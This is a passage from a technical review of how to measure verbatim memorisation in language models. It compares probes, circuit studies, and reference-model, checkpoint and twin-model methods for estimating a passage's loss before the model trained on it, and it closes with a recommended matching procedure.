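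The neurons that regulate a model's confidence may behave differently when it copies text from the prompt. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons", which adjust how spread out the model's predictions are. In GPT-2 Small, their activations changed more than those of other final-layer neurons when the model reached repeated text. Holding these activations at their average from the first occurrence reduced the output's entropy by up to 70%, so the neurons normally keep the model from becoming more confident while it copies. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) finds that they also inhibit copying when the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. Text copied from the prompt and text recited from memory could therefore have the same output probabilities but different activations in the neurons that help to set them.

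One solution is to put a copy in the prompt for both groups, so that the model can copy in each case. But the model may then rely less on its memory of the memorised passage. Slonski observed something like this with memorised speeches:

| Text before the memorised speech | Memorisation probe, layer 15 | Repetition probe, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 2.5 |
| Five versions reworded with synonyms | 47.2 | 44.6 |
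| Five exact copies | 40.8 | 100.0 |

The weights did not change, so the model still had the speech stored when the memorisation reading fell. The result for exact copies suggests that the probe measures more than confidence, because the model should predict a text easily after reading it five times. But Slonski does not report the loss for this case. The reworded versions raised the loss from 0.15 to 0.92 nats, so lower confidence may explain some of the fall there. In either case, when a prompt contains copies of a passage, a low reading on that passage is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

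Researchers would also need to test more than one kind of repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition that follows natural text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and finds different mechanisms and probability distributions behind the same behaviour. A probe that correctly classifies one kind as not memorised may still misclassify the other. The ordinary models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* also copied less accurately as the repeat moved further away, so researchers should check the loss on the second copy rather than assume it is low.

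### Balancing several measures of confidence at once

Another approach is to select data so that confidence has the same distribution in both groups. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, did this for a related signal of how recently a model learned about something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, in six stages that each covered different people. They replaced the names with random aliases so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then asked the model a new question about each alias, such as what it means, and trained probes on the activations to tell which stage the alias came from.

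Probes distinguished aliases from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The test aliases had not appeared in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have succeeded by learning individual aliases. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed all the fine-tuning data from the start or used a model without fine-tuning.

To test whether confidence explained the result, they used a model trained in two stages and calculated seven statistics from its output scores (the numbers it converts into probabilities). These were the entropy, the highest score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, and the scores' mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. The balancing worked as follows:

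1. Divide the range of each statistic into bins.
2. Sort the examples by their combination of bins across all seven statistics.
3. Within each combination, discard examples until both stages have the same number.
4. Train a probe on the remaining examples, and compare it with a probe trained on a random subset of the same size.

Balancing the statistics jointly is stricter than balancing them one at a time, because it also equalises combinations such as high entropy with a high top score. But it requires a lot of data, since five bins per statistic give 78,125 combinations and the probes' full training set had about 12,800 examples. The random subset shows how much accuracy the probe loses from having less data alone.

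If the probes had relied on confidence, the accuracy of the balanced ones should have fallen towards 50%. But they did worse than the randomly reduced ones at only two of the last ten token positions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also generated 20 short continuations from each position and balanced the data on how uncertain and varied they were. That lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but a strong signal remained.

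This is the most careful control for confidence among these studies, but the researchers balanced only the probes' training data and tested every probe on the same unbalanced examples. With balanced training data, using the seven statistics no longer helps a probe during training. The probe may still learn a feature that correlates with confidence in the test examples, and some of its accuracy could then come from that correlation. Testing on balanced examples as well would address this.

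The design also holds difficulty roughly equal, because the aliases were random and the stages used similar data. It can equalise both difficulty and confidence because the variable of interest is when training happened, rather than how far the loss fell. The prompts did not include the correct answer, and the seven statistics measure how sure the model is rather than its loss on that answer.

The finding concerns how recently the model had trained on entities, not verbatim text, and the model had trained on both groups. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether probes could identify the stage in which a particular training question had appeared, accuracy was only about 60%. That signal vanished after 30 more passes over mixed data, whereas accuracy for entities remained at about 63%. Activations can therefore contain information about a model's training that its immediate output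 confidence does not explain, but the evidence is weaker for specific pieces of text. The researchers suggest that the recency signal may reflect some notion of confidence that their statistics did not capture.

Researchers who cannot afford to discard so much data could use conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed to measure what activations add to a baseline. Their baseline was the identity of the words, but it could equally be a set of confidence statistics. The comparison would then be:

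added information = label loss using confidence alone − label loss using confidence and activations

Label loss is the average negative log-probability that a probe gives to the correct label, "memorised" or "not memorised". If a probe typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 from confidence alone and 0.95 from confidence and activations together, the activations lower the loss by about 0.17 nats. The method needs no exact matches, but it can detect little improvement if confidence alone almost perfectly identifies the memorised passages, as it often does for long prose. As with matching, the improvement could also reflect difficulty or style.

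### Controls with the same predicted token

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025) held the predicted token equal instead of the model's confidence in it. They used 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M reproduced exactly. They shortened each passage's opening until the model's continuation differed from the memorised text, to get openings that just fail to trigger recitation.

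One of these openings describes a South Korean fencer. The memorised text continues with a full stop, but the model's top prediction is "who". The control describes a South Korean sprinter whose biography the model has not memorised, and the model's top prediction for it is a full stop. Lasy and colleagues chose each control from passages for which the model's top prediction is the token that continues the memorised text. Among these, they took the passage whose embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text) was closest to that of the memorised passage.

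The two texts in each pair have similar subjects, and the model's predicted token in the control matches the memorised continuation. The model's confidence can still differ, because it might give the full stop in the control a probability of 0.3 or 0.9. It is also not reciting in either case, since it has just departed from the memorised text and has not memorised the control.

Lasy and colleagues swapped activations between paired texts to find a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that accounts for the difference in its output. They measured this difference as the memorised token's score minus the score of the token the model preferred. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, reproduced 95% of the difference. Because this measures how strongly the output favours one token over the other, a circuit that generally selects between a full stop and "who"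 could produce the same result.

The researchers raise a similar possibility, that circuits that prevent recitation may promote other tokens rather than target memorisation. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired text. This may be because such replacements are unlike anything the model normally processes, but it remains unclear how far the circuits depend on the particular pairs. The study offers evidence about how the model chooses whether to continue a memorised passage, but it does not separate memorisation from confidence.

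### Controls that the model also reproduces exactly

Requiring exact reproduction in both groups comes closer to holding confidence fixed, since exact reproduction nearly guarantees a low loss. Dentan and colleagues' distinction between guessed and recalled sequences allows this comparison, because Pythia reproduces both types exactly. They count a sequence as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if the overlap between its opening and its continuation is at least 0.5 on either of two standard measures.

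Their classifiers sorted sequences into guessed, recalled and non-memorised using Pythia's attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on each earlier one. The lowest F1 score for any of the three classes, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 89.0%. With the four categories of Prashanth and colleagues, it was 64.7%. The test results for the three classes can be converted to percentages:

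| True class | Classified as non-memorised | Classified as guessed | Classified as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised | 89.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Guessed | 2.4% | 91.0% | 6.5% |
| Recalled | 4.3% | 6.9% | 88.8% |

Confidence could explain much of the separation between recalled and non-memorised sequences, because the model reproduces only the recalled ones. It is less likely to explain the separation between recalled and guessed sequences. But Dentan and colleagues did not match recalled and guessed sequences on loss, and repetitive text may have an even lower loss than recalled prose.

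The definition of the classes is a more serious limitation. When a continuation overlaps with its opening, tokens attend to earlier copies of themselves, which produces visible diagonal lines in the attention weights. The classifiers could therefore identify guessed sequences by their repetition alone. The result shows that models can reproduce text exactly with different attention patterns, which is a good reason not to treat all extractable text as one group. It does not establish that recalled text produces distinctive attention patterns that easy but non-repetitive text would not. Testing that would require unseen passages that the model completes correctly without copying from their openings.

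### A comparison that removes style but not confidence

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report a memorisation signal that carries over to passages the probe has not seen. They compared well-known texts, mostly software licences, with paraphrases of similar style. One memorised text begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They trained a probe on all pairs except one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair.

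A probe might pass this test by detecting a general difference between any two sets of similar texts. To measure this, they ran the same procedure on two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised, and subtracted the result:

gap = accuracy on memorised text and paraphrases − accuracy on two sets of paraphrases

Averaged over layers, the gap was +0.347 for Pythia-70M, +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and +0.297 for Mistral-7B. Rupa and Andy interpret the gap as specific to memorisation.

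The subtraction cannot rule out confidence as the explanation for the signal. For Pythia-70M, the selection accepted memorised texts only if their loss was below 2.0 nats and paraphrases only if their loss was above 3.0, which guaranteed a difference in confidence. The paraphrases in the second comparison all had high loss. A probe that detected only loss would therefore score close to 1.0 on the first comparison and about 0.5 on the second, a gap of about +0.5, which is larger than any of the reported gaps. The design holds style and length approximately equal, but not confidence.

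#### Controls from the Pile

In an appendix, Rupa and Andy replaced the hand-picked texts with documents from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They scored 4,000 documents by the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. The 30 highest-scoring documents became the memorised set, and the controls came from the lowest-scoring ones. All the sets had the same mix of Pile sources, and 28 of the 30 memorised documents were from GitHub.

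This procedure confirms that the model had trained on the texts, and it equalises their sources, but it makes the difference in confidence as large as possible. The model predicted 98.0% of tokens correctly in the memorised set and 35.3% in the controls. The gap reached +0.413 in this test, and confidence could again explain it.

#### The untrained model

Rupa and Andy also ran the procedure on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights. On a fixed set of seven texts, the average gap was +0.188 for the random-weight model and +0.323 for the trained model. The untrained model has memorised nothing, so about 58% of the trained model's average gap can arise from the words of the texts and the architecture alone. The subtraction therefore does not fully remove differences in wording either.

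In the untrained model, the gap peaks at +0.327 after the first layer and falls to −0.042 after the sixth, while in the trained model it peaks at +0.643 after the fourth and is still +0.241 after the sixth. Training clearly adds something in the later layers, but it gives the model confidence as well as memories, so comparison with an untrained model cannot separate the two. The trained model's peak is also partly due to a low baseline. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a gap of +0.643 means that accuracy on the two sets of paraphrases was at most 0.357, well below chance.

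In a check on GPT-2 Medium, the probe classified some ordinary code snippets as memorised. Rupa and Andy call this a correct detection because several of the snippets had losses between 1.12 and 1.41 nats, which met their criterion for memorised text. But that criterion measures confidence, so a probe that detected only confidence would have made the same classifications.

#### Evidence against a pure confidence signal

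Another result in the same paper is harder to explain by confidence. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new string until its loss was 0.007 nats, or a typical probability of about 99.3% per token. A probe trained on the naturally memorised texts failed to detect the string, scoring 0.500 at six of the seven depths tested and 0.521 at the other. A general detector of either confidence or memorisation should have responded to the string, so the probe may depend on something that the licences and similar texts have in common. Fine-tuning may also have changed the activations in ways that made the probe unreliable.

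They also removed the probe's direction from the activations after the fourth layer. The gap there fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the loss on the memorised texts rose by at most 0.116 nats. The model can evidently make its confident predictions without this direction. The direction could still reflect confidence, since the model may carry the same information in several places, and the gap partly recovered in later layers.

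The paper's strongest evidence is an experiment that removes the model's confidence in memorised strings but not its history of training on them. The researchers trained a small transformer, with about 810,000 parameters, to complete nine openings with fixed strings. They then trained it to imitate a teacher model that had seen the same openings with constantly changing continuations and so had not memorised any. The probability of recall fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, but the paper labels the second figure a minimum, so some strings may have remained more likely.

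A newly trained probe could still distinguish the nine memorised openings from nine control openings, with up to 0.922 accuracy. The best accuracy in the teacher was 0.661, which indicates how well the wording of the openings alone could separate them. Confident recitation cannot explain the difference if the imitation worked equally well for all nine strings. This suggests that memorisation can leave a trace in activations that does not depend on current confidence, though the evidence so far comes only from a tiny model and a handful of artificial strings.

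## Matching on perplexity from before exposure or from a reference model

Researchers who want to measure the total effect of memorisation need to match texts on the unexposed loss, L0, because it reflects a passage's difficulty and training on the passage cannot change it.

Matching on L0 also makes controls easier to find than matching on final loss. If a recited paragraph's L0 is 2.0 nats, any similar unseen passage with a loss of 2.0 can serve as its control, and such passages are common.

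For a control passage that the model never trained on, L0 is the model's current loss on that passage. Researchers have to estimate L0 for a memorised passage because they cannot observe it.

### How errors in the estimate affect the match

Write R for the estimate of L0 and e for its error, so that R = L0 + e. If a memorised passage m and a control c have the same estimate, then:

L0(m) − L0(c) = e(c) − e(m)

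Errors in the reference model's estimates of L0 affect the matching only if they differ between the memorised passage and its control. A reference model that overestimates L0 by 0.5 nats for every passage produces the same pairs as a perfect one, as long as researchers score the controls with it too. If they instead match the memorised passage's loss under the reference model to the control's loss under the studied model, the pair will differ in difficulty by 0.5 nats.

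A more serious error occurs when the reference model has also trained on the memorised passage. Suppose the studied model recites a paragraph from a novel with a final loss of 0.1 nats, and the paragraph's true L0 is 2.0. The reference model has trained on a few copies and gives it a loss of 0.8. The table shows three possible controls that neither model has trained on, assuming that both models give each control the same loss. The last column uses the same invented feature as before, which changes by *a* per nat of memorisation gain and by *b* per nat of L0.

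| Possible control | Loss | Selected by matching on | Memorised minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph from an obscure novel | 2.0 | True L0 | 1.9a |
| Weather report in a fixed format | 0.8 | Contaminated estimate | 1.9a + 1.2b |
| List of consecutive dates | 0.1 | Final loss | 1.9a + 1.9b |

Matching on the contaminated reference's perplexity pairs the passage with the weather report, which is 1.2 nats too easy. If the feature responds only to difficulty, it will differ between the two texts even though the true effect of memorisation is zero. Matching on final loss is the extreme case of this contamination, because the studied model serves as its own reference.

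Contamination would cancel out if it lowered the loss on memorised and control text by the same amount. This is unlikely, because widely copied passages are more likely both to be memorised and to appear in another model's training data.

### An earlier checkpoint

To measure pre-exposure perplexity, researchers find the passage's first occurrence in the training order, load the last checkpoint saved before it and compute the loss. This takes very little computation, but it requires saved checkpoints and a public record of the data order, which are available for Pythia but missing for many other models.

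An early checkpoint's main weakness is that it predicts all text less well than the final model. Suppose that at step 5,000 a paragraph of fiction and a piece of code both have a loss of 4.0 nats. Without training on either, the final model might give the fiction a loss of 3.0 and the code a loss of 1.0, because it has learned the programming language from other files. Matching at step 5,000 would treat them as equally difficult although their L0 differs by 2.0 nats. Researchers can reduce this error by matching code only with code. They also need to score each control at the same checkpoint as its memorised partner, since losses at step 5,000 and step 90,000 are not comparable.

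Heavily duplicated text may have no checkpoint from before the model first trained on it. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, with regular checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. If a passage had 1,000 copies spread evenly through training, the model would have trained on it about seven times by step 1,000. Even with 20 copies in random positions, the first would appear at around step 7,000 on average, only 5% of the way through training. Most of the memorised sequences that Huang and colleagues examined had about 20 copies or more. Pre-exposure perplexity is therefore most accurate for text that first appears late in training, but models seldom memorise text verbatim from the few copies that appear after that point.

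### Subtracting earlier performance instead of matching on it

Lesci and colleagues correct for the weakness of earlier checkpoints by measuring how much the model also improved on text it never trained on. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. For a group of sequences that the model trained on at step g and that researchers test at a later step c, it can be written in terms of average loss:

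average M = (group's loss at g − 1 − group's loss at c) − (unseen text's loss at g − 1 − unseen text's loss at c)

If the group's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.3 nats while the loss on unseen text falls from 3.2 to 2.7, the estimated gain is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 nats. This is the same as estimating the group's average L0 as 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the group, the model's average performance on it would have changed by the same amount as its performance on unseen text. It also assumes that training on the group has no effect before step g. An earlier copy of a sequence would violate this assumption by making the loss at g − 1 too low. Lesci and colleagues used Pythia models trained on deduplicated data to reduce the influence of duplicates.

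They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The main analysis covers the first pass through the data, which ended at about step 95,000. Memorisation was strongest immediately after the model trained on a sequence, particularly early in training. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained none that the method could detect. By the end of the first pass, many groups of sequences showed no statistically significant memorisation, and the groups the model had trained on most recently showed the most.

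On average, sequences that a model saw once, long before the end of training, have little memorisation gain left, so they may work almost as well as unseen text as controls. Sequences from the last part of training are less suitable.

However, the method estimates an average gain for each group, so it cannot provide an L0 for pairing individual passages. Applying it only to recited passages would also make the parallel-trends assumption less plausible. Some of those passages, such as Pythia's list of liver enzymes, became predictable because the model learned from other text. The model would have improved on them more than on typical unseen text even without training on them, and the method would count the extra improvement as memorisation.

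#### What subtraction and matching assume

Subtraction allows the groups to start with different losses, but assumes that without exposure their losses would change equally. Matching pairs passages with equal earlier losses and assumes that without exposure their later losses would also be equal on average. The two methods can give different estimates. Suppose the memorised passages had an average loss of 2.5 nats before exposure. Over the rest of training, the average loss on all unseen text falls from 3.5 to 3.0, but unseen passages that also start at 2.5 only fall to 2.3, because easy text has less room to improve. Subtraction applies the 0.5 drop to the memorised passages and estimates L0, their later loss without exposure, as 2.0, while matching estimates it as 2.3.

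In this example the matched estimate is more credible because it uses text of similar difficulty. If researchers subtracted the improvement on those same unseen passages rather than on all unseen text, they would also get 2.3.

When the outcome is a neuron's activation instead of a loss, subtracting the earlier value from the final one also requires the neuron to have had the same function at both checkpoints, and training may have changed that function. Matching avoids this problem because it uses the earlier checkpoint only to select controls, then compares activations within the final model.

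### A twin model trained without the passage

The most direct way to estimate L0 is to train a twin of the model without the memorised text, as Huang and colleagues did for text they inserted themselves. If the text is already in the training data, researchers must remove every copy before training the twin. They can use one twin for a whole study by removing all the memorised passages together, as *Train Once, Answer All* did with 1,000 sequences, but even one extra training run is too expensive for the largest models.

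Influence functions take less compute, and approximate how a model's weights would change if one training example were missing. Lesci and colleagues explain that they assume a strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point) and training that has fully converged. Language models typically satisfy neither condition, so the estimates can be strongly biased.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a copy. If they leave in versions of a software licence with different company names, the twin's loss measures how predictable the licence is from its variants. That loss is the right L0 for studying the effect of the exact wording, but too low for studying how the model came to know the licence at all.

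Noise in a single twin's estimate can also bias a match in one direction. Suppose the memorised passages have an average L0 of 2.0, the pool of controls has an average of 3.0, and noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in the controls' estimates. Controls with an estimate of 2.0 will then have a true average of about 2.2, because many are harder passages whose estimates were low by chance. Averaging over several twins reduces this bias. But Lesci and colleagues point out that averages over many training runs, as in Zhang and colleagues' measure, describe a model architecture rather than one particular model.

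#### The best loss reachable without the passage

When a model makes many passes over its data, a twin's loss on the missing passage usually falls at first, then rises as the twin overfits to its other training text. L0 can therefore refer to the loss at the end of training or at the twin's best point. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* uses the best point for a measure that it calls contextual memorisation. A string counts as memorised only if training on it brings the loss below the lowest value that the twin ever reaches:

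contextual memorisation = (lowest loss without the string − L1) / lowest loss without the string

Suppose the twin's loss on a string falls to 1.5 nats and then rises to 2.4 by the end of training, while the model trained on the string finishes at 0.2. The counterfactual memorisation gain is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 nats. The contextual threshold is the twin's lowest loss, 1.5 nats, and the trained model's final loss is 1.3 nats below it. The contextual measure is never higher than the counterfactual one.

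The stricter threshold, the twin's best loss, tests whether a model predicts a string better than it ever could by learning from other text. The twin's loss at the same point in training is more suitable for matching. Overfitting also raises the studied model's loss on unseen controls, so comparing that loss with the twin's best loss would mix two stages of training. With a single pass over the data, the twin's two losses should differ little, because the loss on unseen text usually keeps falling.

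In the paper's main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on artificial languages whose rules they wrote. In one, they tracked how Mistral-7B learned three strings of different frequency. With a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, the most common string counted as memorised first, after 6 epochs (full passes over the data), and the others after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures both reversed this order. Common strings shared more of their structure with the rest of the data, so the model could predict them well without being trained on them.

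To avoid retraining for every string, the researchers used unseen strings of the same frequency to estimate the lowest loss. This gives a typical value for that frequency, but they acknowledge that such strings can differ in difficulty. The approximation would probably be much less accurate for ordinary prose, where two sentences that each occur once may have very different L0 values.

### A model trained on the other half of the data

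*TRAP* splits a dataset randomly into two halves and trains one model on each, using the same procedure. Each model acts as the reference for the other. Target reference advantage is the log-probability that a model gives a token from its own half minus the log-probability that the other model gives the same token. Its average over a passage is the reference model's loss minus L1. The reference model's loss estimates L0, so this difference estimates M.

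Two training runs therefore give an estimate for every passage in the dataset. Researchers can check the overall size of the estimates, because the average advantage over all training tokens should equal the gap between test loss and training loss, apart from chance variation.

*TRAP* studies fine-tuning on private information. In one experiment, Pythia-160M learned to extract details from fictional job applications, including secret codes calculated by a hidden rule. Across 35 combinations of dataset size and rule difficulty, the advantage on the codes averaged 0.84 nats when training stopped at the lowest validation loss and 4.03 nats when it continued. In a related experiment, the models memorised almost nothing at the earlier stopping point if the rule was simple enough to learn. Both models could then work out the codes, so the comparison did not count learning the rule as memorising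 its results.

The paper also uses the measure to reduce memorisation, by adding a training penalty for tokens whose advantage exceeds a threshold. Without the penalty, Pythia-160M almost perfectly memorised 20 random numbers hidden among 2,000 examples. With the penalty, all four memorisation scores were 0.08 or lower at one setting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Three of these scores do not use the reference model, which suggests that the advantage reflects real memorisation. However, small scores are imprecise with only 20 numbers.

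#### What the comparison of references found

*TRAP* also compares different reference models for the penalty on a collection of student essays. The original pretrained model was the worst choice. It had not learned the task, so the penalty affected everything that fine-tuning taught, and memorisation stayed almost as high as it was without the penalty. A larger pretrained model helped only slightly.

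Training both models with the penalty, each using the other as its reference, lowered the highest memorisation score in the 70-million-parameter model only from 0.71 to 0.46. Both models had raised the probability of the same tokens, which closed the gap between them without removing the memorisation.

The two failures are what the error equation would predict. A reference that lacks relevant training overestimates L0, and one that has memorised the same text underestimates it. However, these tests measured how well the penalty worked, not how accurately each reference estimated L0.

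#### Limits of splitting the data

A random split works poorly for duplicated text. If a passage has 10 copies and each goes to a random half, the chance that they all end up in the same half is 1 in 512. Researchers need to find the copies first and assign them together.

The estimates also apply only to models trained on half the data. *TRAP* finds that models memorise more of each example when the dataset is smaller, so M may be lower for a model trained on all the data. If a model has already been trained on the full dataset, this design saves no compute compared with retraining a twin.

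### Smaller and unrelated models

The easiest reference to obtain is an existing model, which researchers only need to run on the passages. However, they often do not know whether its training data included those passages. Large collections of web text overlap considerably, and most of them are likely to contain famous books, common licences and religious texts. A model whose training data ends before a passage was written avoids this problem, unless the passage reuses older text. But it may be worse at predicting text on the subject, which makes the estimate of L0 too high.

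Passages that are equally predictable to a small reference model may also differ in predictability for a large model, even if it trained on neither. Suppose a small model gives a loss of 3.5 nats to both a table of atomic masses and a paragraph from a novel. A large model that had trained on neither might give the table a loss of 1.0, because it had learned the values from other text, and the paragraph a loss of 3.0. If the table is the memorised passage and the paragraph is its control, their L0 values differ by 2.0 nats despite equal reference-model perplexity. Such mismatches are most likely for facts and code, where a larger model can use information that a smaller one hasn't learned.

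Researchers can measure this type of error on unseen text, where the studied model's own loss is L0. They could score several thousand unseen passages with both models and, for each type of text, fit a curve that predicts the studied model's loss from the reference model's. If the predictions are typically wrong by 0.6 nats, matching to within 0.1 nats gives a false impression of precision. This check cannot reveal contamination, because it uses only text that neither model has seen.

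Different models may also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. A total loss of 60 nats is 1.2 nats per token if the passage has 50 tokens, but 1.5 if it has 40. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem.

### Measures that only rank passages

Compression length, the size of a passage after a standard program such as zlib has compressed it, helps to identify passages that are likely to be memorised but does not estimate L0. *TRAP* describes a score that divides a model's loss by this length, so a low value means that the model predicts the text much better than its compressed length would suggest. A compressor has no training data, so it cannot be contaminated, but it mainly detects repetition within the passage and does not account for grammar or facts. A 50-token passage contains only about 200 characters, so there is usually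 little repetition. Compression length can therefore help researchers to exclude repetitive text, but it is a poor basis for matching ordinary prose.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a measure that needs only the trained model and a sample of its training data. A sequence counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

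1. The model gives the continuation a high enough probability after its true opening.
2. This probability is much higher than the continuation's average probability after other openings, chosen randomly from the training data.

The second condition excludes continuations that are common everywhere. For example, a model may complete a sentence with "United States of America" because the phrase is common, without having memorised that sentence.

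To test the measure, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, then retrained them without each of 50 sequences in turn. The log ratio of the two probabilities had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual difference. They describe the measure as a way to rank sequences, not a calibrated replacement for retraining, partly because training on a sequence can also raise the probability of its continuation after other openings.

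The ratio differs from M because its baseline changes the opening, whereas L0 keeps the true opening and changes the training data. For example, almost any capable model will continue "41, 42, 43" correctly, but the numbers that follow are unlikely after a random opening, so the ratio would be high although M is close to zero. If a model has memorised a slogan from thousands of copies and the slogan is likely after many openings, the ratio could be low although M is high.

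In larger tests with OPT and Llama models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. About 40% failed in a dataset of sequences that occur only once in the Pile. These percentages do not measure how much of the sequences' low loss comes from L0.

The table compares what each method provides.

| Method | What it provides | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
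| Twin model | L0 for each passage | Full retraining | Remaining near-duplicates, chance |
| Model trained on the other half | L0 for each passage, in models trained on half the data | Two training runs | Copies in both halves, chance |
| Earlier checkpoint | Approximate L0 for each passage | Saved checkpoints and data order | Weaker predictions, earlier copies |
| Difference-in-differences | Average M for a group | Scoring text at many checkpoints | Unequal trends |
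| Contextual threshold | Lowest loss reachable without the passage | Retraining, or similar unseen text | Differences in difficulty within groups |
| Smaller or unrelated model | Approximate L0 after calibration | Running the model | Contamination, different abilities |
| Compression length | Ranking only | Almost none | Ignores language and facts |
| Prior-aware ratio | Ranking only | Thousands of random openings | Continuations that depend on a pattern in the opening |

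### A recommended procedure

The following procedure is a recommendation derived from the argument above, and none of the studies discussed has tested it as a whole.

1. **State the causal question.** Match on L0 to estimate the total effect of memorisation on activations. Use L1 only to test whether memorised text differs from other text that the model predicts equally well.

2. **Choose the span.** Compute the loss on the tokens where the activations will be measured, which will usually be in the continuation. Keep the length fixed, and record the loss on the opening separately.

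3. **Estimate L0 with two references.** Choose references that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a pre-exposure checkpoint and an independent model with known training data. Search that data for copies and near-duplicates, and calibrate both references on unseen text. If they give a memorised passage losses of 0.8 and 2.1 nats after calibration, and rarely disagree this much on unseen text, the lower estimate is probably contaminated.

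4. **Match the passages.** Score memorised passages and controls with the same reference, and set the tolerance in nats instead of perplexity points. Match within each type of text, and also on token rarity where possible. Use controls that the model never trained on, or saw once long before the end of training.

5. **Check balance and common support.** Compare the two groups' averages and ranges for L0, token rarity and opening perplexity, using a model that never trained on the passages for the last of these. Report how many memorised passages have no suitable control and how they differ from the rest. Then repeat the match with each reference separately. If the result appears with only one of them, it may depend on that reference's errors.

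6. **Match on final perplexity as a separate test.** Select a new set of controls for this comparison instead of matching on L0 and L1 together. Report the result beside the L0 match, with the remaining difference in L0 between the groups, so that readers can see how much harder the memorised passages are than their controls.
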